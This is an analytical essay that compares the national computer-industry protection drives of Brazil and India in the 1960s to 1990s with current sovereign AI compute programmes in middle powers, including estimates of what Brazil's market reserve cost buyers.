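# What past national computing sovereignty drives suggest about middle-power AI compute strategies

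## What is a computing sovereignty drive, and what are governments building now?

A computing sovereignty drive is a sustained effort by a government to bring a country's computers, or the firms and skills behind them, under national control. In the first of two big rounds, from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, Brazil, India, France, Japan, South Korea and others tried to build their own computer industries while IBM, an American company, dominated the world market. The second round began around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and this time governments want the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). By mid-2026, 67 countries had at least one such project, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

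The first round of computing sovereignty drives is over, so economists and historians can assess what it cost and what it left behind in industry, skills and the competence of the state. The second has barely begun. How much we can learn about the second from the first depends on how similar they are, which is hard to judge because officials and salesmen now use the word "sovereign" for very different things.

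### Compute, sovereign AI and middle powers

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Inference is running the model, which happens each time someone asks it a question. Both rely on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, led a state-backed consortium that trained a language model on between 1,024 and 1,536 GPUs for about 73 days, according to the project list in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, also includes in compute the software that makes the chips usable, such as Nvidia's CUDA, and the servers, cabling and cooling around them.

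Hardly any government outside the United States and China is trying to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. About two-thirds of the sovereign models that countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but CNAS judges that all the sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. Many governments instead take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run, and adapt it to local languages.

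Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, funds or subsidises and allots to chosen users. "Public" refers to who pays, so the term covers both a supercomputer open to every university in the country and a block of GPUs that a ministry reserves for one company.

Sovereign AI is a looser term, covering government-backed compute, models or data meant to give a country more control over AI. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of strategies and explicitly not as autarky. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) rules out full self-sufficiency even for the US and China, because the supply chains are too entangled. South Korea's lead AI strategist has nonetheless called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or state.

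The countries in question are mostly middle powers, meaning states that cannot match the US or China in AI but have the means to shape their own course. This is different from being a middle-income country, a World Bank category based on national income per head. Chatham House's list of middle powers includes rich countries such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, as well as middle-income ones such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam. Vietnam moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income only in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), and Business Standard (2026) reported a forecast that India might need another four years to do the same. China is still a middle-income country but is not a middle power in AI. The distinction matters because Brazil and India ran their computing sovereignty drives as poor or middle-income economies short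 of foreign currency, so their experience may carry over better to Vietnam than to Canada.

### Three levels of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three levels of sovereignty: whether the compute is on the country's territory, whether the country's own companies own the data centres, and whether the accelerators come from the country's own chip vendors. A minister who announces "sovereign compute" may be claiming sovereignty at any of these levels.

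A European government might provide land and a cheap power contract for a data centre with 5,000 Nvidia GPUs that an American cloud company owns and runs. This data centre would pass the territorial test and fail the other two. Local inspectors could enter it, local courts would have jurisdiction, and local firms would get capacity nearby. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad, a worry that Chatham House finds growing even among US allies. The data centre could also get its next generation of chips only from a supplier whose government decides which countries may buy them. If a domestic phone company bought the data centre, the worry about data access would ease, but the dependence on American chips would not change.

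Legally, the example is not a simple pass or fail. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that apply at once. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens in its territory. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. Two or three governments may therefore claim authority over the same data centre, and which of them can access the data or switch off a customer depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

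The middle test is also hard to apply to some real projects. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs and uses infrastructure from Core42, an Emirati company. But Oracle, an American company, operates it. Hawkins and her co-authors look at who owns a data centre, while Richardson and his co-authors look at who operates it, so the two approaches could give opposite answers in a case like this.

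Territory is the easiest level to obtain, since foreign vendors will sell it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let customers confine processing to chosen regions, in some cases with a simple setting. Ownership is much rarer. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that a census of nine large cloud providers by Hawkins and colleagues found accelerators in 33 countries, but only the US, China and a handful of European states hosted accelerators owned by their own firms. The census leaves out small local providers, so domestic ownership is probably a little more common than it shows. Chips are the hardest level. Even the US passes only because the test is based on who sells the accelerator. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American firms design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

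### Four instruments

Governments in both rounds have had roughly four ways to act.

Governments can close the market to foreign competitors. The strictest form is a market reserve, which lets only domestically owned firms supply a given product at home. Brazil applied one to small computers. The usual defence is infant-industry protection, the idea that a new industry needs protecting from foreign competitors until it can compete with them.

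Governments can back a national champion, a domestic firm that the state picks and supports with money, orders or protection. France formed one by merger in 1966.

Governments can license foreign technology with conditions attached. They let a foreign company in, or let local firms buy its designs, in return for patents, local manufacture, or a share of the ownership. Japan made IBM license its patents to Japanese manufacturers as a condition of producing there. Such bargains can fail, as when India asked IBM to give up full ownership of its Indian business and IBM left.

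Governments can also provide public compute by running or subsidising a shared facility, buying computing capacity and allotting it to users. Davies and Vipra distinguish general-purpose supercomputers such as those of the European Union's EuroHPC programme, machines built specifically for AI such as Britain's AI Research Resource, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers or subsidies that users spend with commercial providers. India's subsidised pool of GPUs is an example of the last type. Someone must then decide who gets access. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, for instance, steers capacity towards national research priorities and guarantees a share to two state bodies, the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute.

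From 1965 to 1992, governments typically relied on closing the market, backing a champion and licensing on terms, whereas the shared facility is typical now. Governments were already buying supercomputers for weather forecasters and weapons laboratories decades ago, but those machines served science and defence, and industrial policy was pursued separately. The older tools remain in use. For example, Saudi Arabia has a national champion in HUMAIN, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Outright market closure is hard to find in the current wave, though CNAS's project counts would not show it because its index excludes pure regulation.

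The biggest difference between the two rounds is that the old drives mostly paid people to make computers, while the new ones mostly pay for people to use computers made by others. A failed manufacturer could still leave behind engineers who knew how to design a machine, but it is unclear what renting GPUs will leave behind. However, subsidising use doesn't force a country's businesses to put up with inferior equipment for years, which was the usual complaint against protection.

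Outcomes also depend on more than the choice of instrument. In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He attributed much of the difference between them to how coherent state agencies were and how closely they worked with business. He classed Korea's state as developmental, while those of Brazil and India sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

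### The wave since 2023

The best count of current sovereign AI projects is the CNAS index, updated in August 2026 with data to June, which lists 185. Infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers, GPU clusters and schemes for access to them) accounts for 59%, models for 32% and data for 9%. Infrastructure and model projects grew at about the same pace until mid-2024. Infrastructure has grown faster since then, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. In 2023 the index covered 16 governments, most of them wealthy, but poorer countries have since joined, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Pakistan in early 2026. Still, 40% of the countries have only one project, and India has the most, with 11.

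These figures measure activity, not capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets a floor of $2 million in public money for infrastructure projects with a published budget, and it includes projects that governments have formally announced but not begun. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud counts as one project, as does a shared research facility at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. The hardware must be in the country or region, but a local firm need not own it and the chips need not be local, so a project can count as sovereign by passing only the first of the three levels. Because the index leaves out the US and China, readers can't use it to judge whether the rest of the world is catching up with them.

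The lopsided split between infrastructure and data may be a problem in itself. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, offer a simple model of why. They score a country's data (D) and compute (C) from 0 to 1, and let its control over its own AI models (M) depend on both:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1.

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how much capability each unit of money yields, and θ is the strength of the link between data and compute. Because D and C multiply, a shortage of one reduces the benefit of the other. A country with 0.8 on compute and 0.1 on data gets a product of 0.08, while one with 0.45 on each has the same total but gets about 0.2. Singh and Sengupta assume these relationships and do not estimate them, so the formula proves nothing about any real budget. However, the legacy of the old drives could enter the formula through the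 term a, which they describe as depending on institutions, depth of suppliers and skill in execution. An earlier computer programme might have left these behind, or failed to.

### Two meanings of concentration

Supporters of public compute often say that it will spread AI capability more widely. They may mean that it will reduce concentration across countries or within a country. Concentration across countries is the degree to which a few countries and their firms hold the world's AI capability. This is very high. CNAS, using 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the US and China. Concentration within a country is the degree to which a few organisations receive that country's public compute.

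A hypothetical example shows how spreading compute across countries differs from spreading access within one. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute, of which the US and China hold 900. A middle power buys 10 more, installs them at home under its own ownership, and gives them all to one company. The US and China's combined share falls from 90% to 89.1%, but one company controls all the new compute. Suppose instead that the government spends the same money on vouchers for 500 university laboratories. The laboratories use them to buy computing from an American cloud company, which adds the 10 units in Virginia. Access within the country is then broad, but the US and China's share rises to 90.1%.

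If the American company puts those 10 units in the middle power's capital city, a government could truthfully report the leaders' share as either 89.1%, counted by territory, or 90.1%, counted by ownership.

Davies and Vipra see a tension between the two aims as well as a difference in how they are measured. A government has reason to concentrate its GPUs in one place if it wants a national contender in AI, but to share them out if it wants many groups to use AI for public purposes, and few governments have enough GPUs to do both.

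## What did Brazil's closed computer market cost, and what did it produce?

Brazil closed its computer market more tightly than other countries did in the first round of computing sovereignty drives. In *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, Luzio (1994) singles out Brazil's policy for the range of products it covered and for how firmly it kept foreigners out. The state made few of the machines and relied mainly on private firms. For about fifteen years, a Brazilian business that wanted a small computer generally had to buy one from a Brazilian-owned manufacturer, buy a smuggled one, or go without.

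### How the market closed

Until the 1970s every computer in Brazil came from abroad. IBM had been in the country since 1917, but mostly to sell and service machines. *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck 2012) describes an unlikely alliance that set out to end this dependence. Universities were training computer engineers who found few jobs designing computers. The navy had bought six British frigates packed with electronics and disliked depending on foreign companies to maintain them. After the oil shock of 1973–74 the government also needed to save foreign currency, and computer imports had grown by 600% in five years, to $100 million in 1974.

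In December 1975 the government gave CAPRE, a small agency in the planning ministry, the power to approve or refuse all computer imports. IBM tried to preempt a ban by starting to make a minicomputer in São Paulo state in 1976. Minicomputers were mid-sized machines, much smaller and cheaper than the mainframes that ran a whole bank or ministry. About 400 local businesses expressed interest in IBM's machine, but the government ordered the company to shut the production line and export the machines it had already built.

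CAPRE took the first steps toward a market reserve in July 1976, and in June 1977 it invited companies to compete for the right to make minicomputers. Sixteen applied. CAPRE rejected all seven foreign companies and chose three Brazilian ones to join Cobra, a manufacturer the state had helped set up in 1974. CAPRE added a fifth company a year later. These firms could license a foreign design only once and had to develop later models themselves, so that they would not go back to a foreign supplier for every new generation. The royalties they paid could not exceed 3% of sales.

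Brazil's older import rules had protected anyone who manufactured on Brazilian soil, including foreign subsidiaries. The reserve looked at ownership instead, so IBM could not sell a minicomputer in Brazil even if Brazilian workers built it there. The rules differed by type of machine:

- Foreign companies could still make and sell mainframes, using their own technology.
- Only Brazilian firms could make minicomputers, though they could start from a licensed foreign design.
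- Only Brazilian firms could make microcomputers, the desktop machines that we now call PCs, and officially they had to use Brazilian technology. In practice they copied American designs.

IBM therefore kept the top of the market and kept testing its lower boundary. Around 1980, SEI, the agency that had replaced CAPRE, gave IBM permission to make a small mainframe in Brazil. SEI set a minimum memory size so that IBM could not strip the machine down to compete with Brazilian minicomputers. It also required 85% local content, capped Brazilian sales at 242 machines over four years, and made IBM export three machines for every two it sold in Brazil.

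### The 1984 law, the American trade case and the end of the reserve

By 1984 military rule was ending, and supporters of the reserve feared that an elected government would drop it. Those supporters now included some of Brazil's biggest banks, which had invested in computer firms. Congress passed the Informatics Law that October, with one senator voting against it. The law gave SEI control over imports until October 1992. To count as Brazilian, a company needed permanent residents of Brazil to hold all its voting shares and at least 70% of its total shares, and it had to control its own technology and management. SEI had to approve any project in which such a company used Brazilian technology. A foreign company could make a product only if no Brazilian company could supply it.

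The law covered chips, software and any product that used digital technology. SEI had already extended the reserve to medical instruments and testing equipment. When it tried to add car electronics, car makers objected that local parts would put their exports at risk, and SEI backed down.

On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, President Reagan announced an investigation of the market reserve under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows a president to retaliate against unfair trade practices. According to Beck, Reagan's main aim was to placate a Congress angry about the trade deficit. The computer companies had not asked for help. IBM was doing well in mainframes and did not want trouble, and no American firm answered the US trade office's request for written submissions.

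The dispute resumed in 1987, when SEI refused to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system in Brazil. SEI said a Brazilian firm, Scopus, already had an equivalent, although Scopus later admitted copying parts of it from MS-DOS. In November Reagan announced punitive tariffs worth $105 million on Brazilian goods. Brazil then passed a software law with copyright protection and allowed a newer version of MS-DOS, and in February 1988 the US suspended the planned tariffs.

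The reserve survived the dispute, but SEI had become more flexible. It approved a data-processing venture between IBM and a Brazilian steel group, and a $130 million investment by Texas Instruments that included a chip plant. Beck partly credits American pressure. But SEI had also lost the military's protection, and Brazilian companies were complaining loudly about the computers they had to buy, so it is hard to say how much the trade case achieved.

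Fernando Collor took office as president in March 1990 after promising free-market reforms. In October 1991 Congress passed a law abolishing the local content rules, the licence requirement for entering the industry, and the ban on technology ventures with foreigners. The law took effect a year later, so on paper the reserve lasted its full eight-year term, but enforcement weakened before the end. Tariffs replaced the reserve. The duty on finished products fell from 50% to 40% and then to 35%, while the duty on critical inputs such as chips fell to zero.

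### How far behind were Brazilian computers?

Most early assessments of the reserve relied on anecdotes. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used prices instead. They assembled 2,461 observations on 513 Brazilian-made microcomputers between October 1984 and July 1992 from price lists that the São Paulo newspaper *Folha* printed regularly. (Their regression table gives 2,567 observations, without explaining the difference.) Nearly all the machines were copies of IBM or Apple designs, which made them easier to compare with American ones.

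Average prices would be misleading here because a typical PC in 1992 could do far more than one in 1984. A hedonic price index deals with this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. Luzio and Greenstein fitted an equation of this form:

ln(price) = constant + quarter effect + age effect + Σ(coefficient × feature) + error

The features included memory, disk capacity, type of processor and whether the price covered a monitor. The quarter effects capture price changes that the features and the model's age cannot explain, so they trace the price of a machine of constant quality. The index for a given quarter is 100 times e raised to the power of that quarter's effect minus the first quarter's effect.

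The coefficient on memory, for instance, was 0.361, with memory measured in logarithms, so doubling the memory multiplied the price by 2^0.361, or about 1.28. Suppose a PC with 512 kilobytes sold in 1986 for the same price as an otherwise identical PC with 256 kilobytes in 1985. The quality-adjusted price would have fallen by about 22%.

By this measure the protected industry improved quickly. Quality-adjusted dollar prices fell by an average of 8% per quarter, or about 28% a year. But computers were improving quickly everywhere, and Brazil's never caught up. In 1985 a Brazilian buyer could get what an American could have bought for the same money in mid-1981. By 1990 the technical lag was more than five years, and it shrank to about four after Collor took office. Overall, Luzio and Greenstein put the lag at three to five years.

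Beck reports a gap of only one to two years for standard microcomputers, but he measures how long Brazilians waited for a technology to go on sale, whatever its price. A machine could reach Brazilian shops a year late and still cost what Americans had paid several years earlier.

### What did buyers lose?

Luzio and Greenstein then estimated how much consumer surplus buyers would have gained from free imports. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. The estimate used three numbers. The first was legal sales of Brazilian microcomputers, which were $126.5 million in 1984. The second was k, the share by which the price would fall if imports were free. An American machine cost 0.534 times as much as an equivalent Brazilian one that year, so k was 1 − 0.534 = 0.466. The third was the elasticity of demand, for which they took a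 value of 1.5 from American data, meaning that a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 1.5%.

Buyers would have saved 46.6% on the machines they already bought, which comes to $59.0 million. They would also have bought about 70% more machines (1.5 × 46.6%). Some of these extra buyers would have been nearly willing to pay the old price and others would barely have been tempted by the new one, so on average each gains about half of the price cut. That adds $20.6 million. In one line:

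loss = k × sales × (1 + 1.5k/2) = 0.466 × $126.5m × 1.35 ≈ $79.6m

The same method gives these results for the following years:

| Year | Legal sales ($m) | US price ÷ Brazilian price | Extra cost in Brazil | Estimated loss to buyers ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 126.5 | 0.534 | 87% | 79.6 |
| 1985 | 383.9 | 0.633 | 58% | 179.4 |
| 1986 | 745.6 | 0.697 | 43% | 276.9 |
| 1987 | 644.0 | 0.844 | 18% | 112.1 |
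| 1988 | 279.2 | 0.789 | 27% | 68.3 |

Over the five years, the losses totaled $716 million, or about 33% of what buyers spent on legal machines. Even in 1986, the worst year, the loss was about 0.1% of Brazil's national income.

Luzio and Greenstein's *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995), the journal version of the 1993 paper, reports a lower loss in its abstract, "approaching 20 percent" of domestic spending on microcomputers. The abstract does not explain the change, but a sign in the formula may. The 1993 paper prints a minus where its own table requires a plus, and recalculating with the minus gives $453 million, or about 21%. That is close to the later figure, though it may be a coincidence. The plus is correct here because the sales were recorded at the high, protected price, whereas a minus would suit sales recorded after the price had fallen. Until someone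 explains the revision, it is better to cite both figures than to average them.

The price ratios have a bigger problem. In the 1993 paper's introduction, Brazilian prices are 70 to 100% above international ones, but in its table the gap is in that range only in 1984 and is down to 18% by 1987. Beck cites a Brazilian consultancy's 1987 survey in which a standard PC with a printer cost an average of $5,850 in Brazil, more than three times the US average of $1,850. Using that ratio in the formula would raise the estimated loss for 1987 from $112 million to about $670 million.

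The survey's figure may be too high for this purpose, since it includes a printer and compares average prices for one set-up. But the table's later ratios are also shaky. Luzio and Greenstein measured the ratio only for 1984 and worked out the rest from how fast prices fell in each country, using an official exchange rate that the Brazilian government froze for part of 1986. The table also implies that Brazilian prices fell faster than American ones until 1987, although Luzio and Greenstein conclude that Brazilian machines improved more slowly. And a gap of 18 or 27% is hard to reconcile with a lag of three to five years in a market where prices fell this fast. I would rely more on the lag and the 1984 price gap than on the ratio for any single later year.

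Luzio and Greenstein call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out businesses that would have worked better with better computers and puts no value on models Brazilians could not buy at all. But the estimate may be too high because it assumes free imports would have sold at American prices. Beck notes that imported computers were still expensive after the market opened, partly because of tariffs and partly because foreign companies chose to charge more. Some of the money buyers lost also went to Brazilian manufacturers, so it was not lost to Brazil. If manufacturers kept half of buyers' losses, the net cost from 1984 to 1988 would be about $358 million on the 1993 figures.

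### Smuggling

Many Brazilians avoided the reserve by buying smuggled computers. In the 1987 survey, a smuggled PC cost an average of $2,460, a third more than in the US but less than half the legal Brazilian price. Smuggled goods can't be counted precisely, but Beck reports estimates that they made up a quarter of all microcomputers in use that year, and that illegal trade in electronic equipment and software was worth about $300 million a year. By 1991, according to a *Chicago Tribune* report that Luzio and Greenstein cite, smuggled machines made up 65% of the PC market.

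Because of smuggling, the cost of protecting the computer industry fell most heavily on the large organisations that Brazil needed to become more productive, including its exporters. Large companies and government offices were easy targets for raids, so they mostly bought legal machines. Individuals and small buyers bought illegal ones and accepted the risk of breakdowns. Smuggling also took away sales that the reserve was supposed to guarantee to Brazilian firms.

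### Why did the industry lag?

Much of the problem was the cost of parts. Brazilian manufacturers had to buy many components locally, and Luzio and Greenstein cite prices of two to five times the international level for basic items such as transistors, capacitors and picture tubes. A few firms dominated the supply of these parts and had little reason to cut prices. Imported chips were also costly to obtain. The local content rules were meant to develop the domestic industry more deeply, but they made its final products more expensive.

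Brazil could not easily solve this by making its own chips. SEI chose three Brazilian companies to make them and promised $70 million in incentives over five years, but a single modern plant producing a limited range of chips cost about $100 million. In 1986 Brazil still imported most of its integrated circuits.

Protection and a booming market attracted hundreds of computer makers, but they were too small. The average Brazilian firm sold less than $5 million worth of equipment in 1985. The five largest accounted for 89% of Brazilian firms' sales in 1979 but only 46% in 1985. The industry spent about 10% of its sales on research and development, a respectable share, but in 1986 this came to only $154 million across some 310 firms, less than a thirtieth of what IBM alone spent.

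Luzio and Greenstein list bureaucratic barriers to new suppliers among the reasons for the lag, while Beck blames fragmentation. Both may be right about different parts of the industry, with too few companies making components and too many assembling computers from them. A government that wants both competition and large-scale production needs either a very big home market or exports. Brazil had less than 3% of the world market, and its national firms exported only about $5 million of equipment in 1986.

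The one-licence rule failed for a different reason. By the early 1980s, the minicomputer makers had not yet mastered the already dated designs they had licensed in 1977, and foreign companies had moved on to more powerful "superminis". In 1984 SEI approved a second round of foreign licences, arguing that superminis were a new class of machine and so the rule still held. By then, the licensed models had been on sale abroad for one to four years. A director of one Brazilian firm told Beck that keeping up with technology took at least as much effort as catching up.

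### What did Brazil get in return?

The reserve's designers wanted Brazilians to own computer companies, design products and hold skilled jobs. They were not aiming for cheap computers, and they expected buyers to bear the cost in the early years. Brazil achieved much of what they wanted. Between 1979 and 1986, Brazilian firms' annual sales of data-processing equipment rose from $190 million to $1.3 billion, and foreign companies' share of the market fell from 77% to 45%. Between 1981 and 1986, employment in Brazilian firms rose from 8,800 to about 34,600, while foreign companies cut about 4,800 jobs. Brazilian firms were especially strong in bank automation, and they put far more of their graduates into development than foreign companies did.

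These figures come largely from SEI, which had an interest in showing success, and the worldwide microcomputer boom accounts for part of the growth. Anyone could buy the necessary chips on the open market, which made it easy to start assembling PCs. Still, Brazilian firms would probably not have taken so much of a new market if IBM and Apple had been free to sell there. Beck argues convincingly that the Brazilian firms would have employed fewer people without the reserve.

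The reserve also gave Brazil bargaining power. Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and Data General refused to license their technology in 1977, when they expected the policy to collapse, but all three agreed in 1984. They wanted a share of a large and growing market, and seven years of consistent policy had convinced them that there was no other way to enter it. A smaller country, or one that changed its policy every few years, might not have obtained these licenses.

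The gains in control were less impressive. IBM still sold $812 million in goods and services in 1986, more than five times as much as the largest Brazilian firm, and was more profitable. Some buyers unhappy with Brazilian minicomputers moved up to IBM's small mainframes, even though these cost much more. The country's computing trade went from a surplus of $63 million in 1977 to a deficit of $426 million in 1986, not counting smuggled goods. Beck concludes that Brazil shifted its dependence from foreign computers to foreign chips and software.

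Whether this was worth the price depends partly on what else the money could have bought. By the 1993 estimate, microcomputer buyers lost about $277 million in 1986, nearly twice what the whole Brazilian computer industry spent on research and development. Luzio and Greenstein suggest that direct research subsidies might have been cheaper. Subsidies would at least have appeared in the budget, and the rest of the economy could have kept buying better machines. But subsidies alone might not have persuaded the banks to invest or Digital to license its designs, since both were responding to a closed market.

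### What did Brazil gain by being stricter than Mexico?

Mexico offers a partial test because it also bargained with foreign computer companies in the 1980s but asked less of them than Brazil did. From the start, Mexico aimed to supply its home market at internationally competitive standards, which was not an immediate concern in Brazil. It set requirements for local content, research spending and the ratio of exports to imports. It obtained export commitments from foreign companies and at first persuaded them to accept minority stakes in joint ventures to make microcomputers.

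In Beck's comparison of Brazil and Mexico, Brazil's stricter approach drew large Brazilian banks and industrial groups into the computer business, built up more local technical ability, and held back the multinationals for more than a decade. Mexico's gains were narrower, but they included exports, where Brazilian-owned firms were weakest. By the end of the period, both countries had lost some of their gains and were becoming more dependent on foreign capital again.

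The closed market seems to have given Brazil time and domestic ownership, but not lasting independence. We can't conclude from comparing Brazil with Mexico that strictness alone made the difference. Foreign companies wanted to enter Brazil's large home market, whereas Mexico attracted them more as a base for exports, and Mexico's policy had less political support and did not last as long. We also can't say what the extra domestic ownership cost, because Luzio and Greenstein compared Brazilian prices with American ones, not Mexican ones.

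### Debt, inflation and the collapse

The effects of Brazil's closed computer market are harder to judge because the policy coincided with one of the worst economic periods in the country's history, and much of the turmoil would have hurt computer firms in an open market too. Brazil owed more than $100 billion abroad. When it stopped repaying its debts in early 1987, manufacturers waited so long for imported components that many halted production. High interest rates made it expensive to borrow and to hold stocks of parts. A stabilisation plan produced a brief boom in 1986, followed by a recession in which even well-financed computer firms lost money.

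The turmoil also distorts the price statistics. Prices fell faster under Collor, who had promised to open the market, but much of the apparent acceleration in dollar prices reflects the exchange rate. Measured in dollars, quality-adjusted prices fell by 4.6% per quarter before 1990 and by 15% per quarter afterwards. Measured in Brazilian currency after inflation, the quarterly fall sped up only from 6.6% to 9.4%.

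The industry's collapse is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Between 1989 and 1992, total computing sales fell by 32%, sales by Brazilian-owned firms by 47%, and research spending by 67%. Foreign competition was one cause, and some buyers put off purchases because they expected better imports soon. But Brazil was also in a severe recession with very high inflation, and Beck finds imports did not surge at first. Several leading firms survived by forming ventures with the companies the reserve had kept out. IBM took 49% of a venture with SID, one of the three firms CAPRE had chosen in 1977, and later raised its stake to 70%.

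## What did India gain and lose by building its own computers and seeing IBM leave?

India started building computers earlier than Brazil and relied more on the state. Brazil reserved its market for private Brazilian firms, whereas India relied mainly on one government-owned manufacturer for most of the 1970s and restricted Indian private firms almost as firmly as foreign ones. IBM left after refusing to comply with a law on foreign ownership. The planned computer industry stayed small, but India's software industry, which few officials had planned, became one of the largest in the world. Scholars still disagree about whether India's computer policy helped its software industry grow.

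### TIFRAC

India's first home-built digital computer came from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay (now Mumbai). According to Google Arts & Culture's *India's First Digital Computer*, the team started with six people who had master's degrees in physics and had never used a computer. They had a pilot machine running by late 1956 and finished the full-scale version in 1959. The institute commissioned it in February 1960 and later named it TIFRAC.

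In *Computing in the Age of Decolonization* (2026), the historian Dwai Banerjee explains why TIFRAC, though impressive, led nowhere. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn't* summarises his account. TIFRAC was as fast as IBM's machines and used the same kind of memory, made of small magnetic rings. But in 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, a language that let scientists write programs as formulas instead of long lists of machine instructions. FORTRAN needed four times as much memory as TIFRAC had. The engineers had planned to import more memory as their work grew, but India ran short of foreign currency in 1958. A group of lenders organised by the World Bank demanded that India open its markets to Western capital in return for rescue loans, and the engineers could no longer afford the extra memory.

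Nobody built a second TIFRAC, and the institute later bought foreign computers. Banerjee is right that the engineers could not have foreseen FORTRAN. But more memory would probably have kept TIFRAC useful for only a few more years, because it ran on vacuum tubes and manufacturers abroad were already switching to transistors. India also had no company ready to produce the machine in quantity.

Indian students learned the new way of programming, using FORTRAN, on an imported computer. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur installed the machine, an IBM 1620, in August 1963 and made programming compulsory for all its engineering students, according to Mistree (2018) in *From Produce and Protect to Promoting Private Industry*.

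### A state manufacturer for the whole country

In 1963 the government asked a committee under the physicist Homi Bhabha, the institute's founder, to plan an electronics industry. The committee advised importing large computers and making small ones at home. Bhabha died in a plane crash in 1966 before he could submit the report, and his death delayed some of its recommendations.

India gave the job of making computers to the Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), a state company that grew out of the atomic energy programme. According to The Hindu (2021), ECIL built its first model, the TDC-12, in the laboratory in 1969 and produced it in the factory in 1971. In 1974 an official panel concluded that ECIL could meet all of India's demand for minicomputers. The government set up a fund of Rs 100 million, partly to build a core staff of 300 engineers, technicians and marketing managers.

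ECIL made working computers of its own design, but very few. A ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (1981), the upper house of parliament, listed 50 TDC-312s and 69 of the larger TDC-316s over ten years, together worth Rs 250 million, or about Rs 2.1 million each. The electronics department had also given the company Rs 40 million for research. Mistree counts 98 machines sold between 1971 and 1978, about one a month. All but four went to government departments and universities, which had to buy from ECIL.

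Sources disagree about whether ECIL was late. Frontline's *The road to IT greatness*, which defends the company, says ECIL met its deadlines of 1976 for the TDC-316 and 1980 for the medium-sized TDC-332. But the minister told parliament in November 1981 that ECIL was only then starting production of the TDC-332. Perhaps ECIL had a prototype ready in 1980 but customers had to wait longer.

ECIL's next large project, a mainframe factory, went worse. India's state auditor, the CAG, reported that the factory cost Rs 317 million and began commercial production in February 1990. It lost Rs 10 million in its first year and Rs 78 million in its second, and ECIL decided that the factory was not commercially viable.

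The trouble came partly from government bodies working against each other. In the early 1970s officials decided that India needed its own chip industry before it could have a proper computer industry, so they restricted chip imports. But the electronics department made no serious start on chips until 1978. ECIL was allowed to import chips but never produced computers on a large scale, while private firms that might have done so could not get the chips. Meanwhile another committee, worried about jobs, required organisations to get labour's consent before introducing computers, which shrank the market ECIL was meant to serve. From the 1970s other ministries and several state governments also founded electronics companies, which competed with ECIL for staff and money.

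C.R. Subramanian, whose history of Indian computing is reviewed in India Environment Portal's *A case of computer breakdown?*, blames the insistence on total self-reliance for long delays and obsolete equipment. Subramanian thinks India would have moved faster if it had imported components or even whole sub-systems. Brazil's manufacturers had a similar complaint about local content rules, although they at least competed with one another.

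### How IBM came to leave

IBM had been in India since 1952. By the 1960s its main business there was importing used 1401 computers, reconditioning them in Bombay and renting them out for as much as $190,000 a year. It charged its standard worldwide rates for these old machines. Some officials accused it of profiteering, and an official inquiry took up the accusation. IBM replied that its rents also paid for maintenance, engineers and help with programming.

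The government asked IBM to share ownership of its Indian business in 1966 and again in 1968. IBM said it would rather leave, and the government gave way. The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, which took effect in January 1974, made it harder for the government to give way again. The act applied to every industry, and Coca-Cola also left because of it. Foreign shareholders had to reduce their stake to 40%, but they could keep 51% of a company with mixed activities, 74% of one that used sophisticated technology, and 100% only if the company produced purely for export.

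*Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) traces the negotiations. In November 1975 the Reserve Bank of India told IBM to cut its stake in its Indian business to 40%. In April 1976 IBM proposed splitting the business in two. It would own 40% of a company running its four data centres and all of a second company that would supply computers and handle exports. It also offered to export everything it made in India and, according to Mistree, to spend 26% of its Indian profits on a research centre. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi lost the 1977 election. The new government refused to make an exception for IBM, which ceased operations in India on 28 May 1978.

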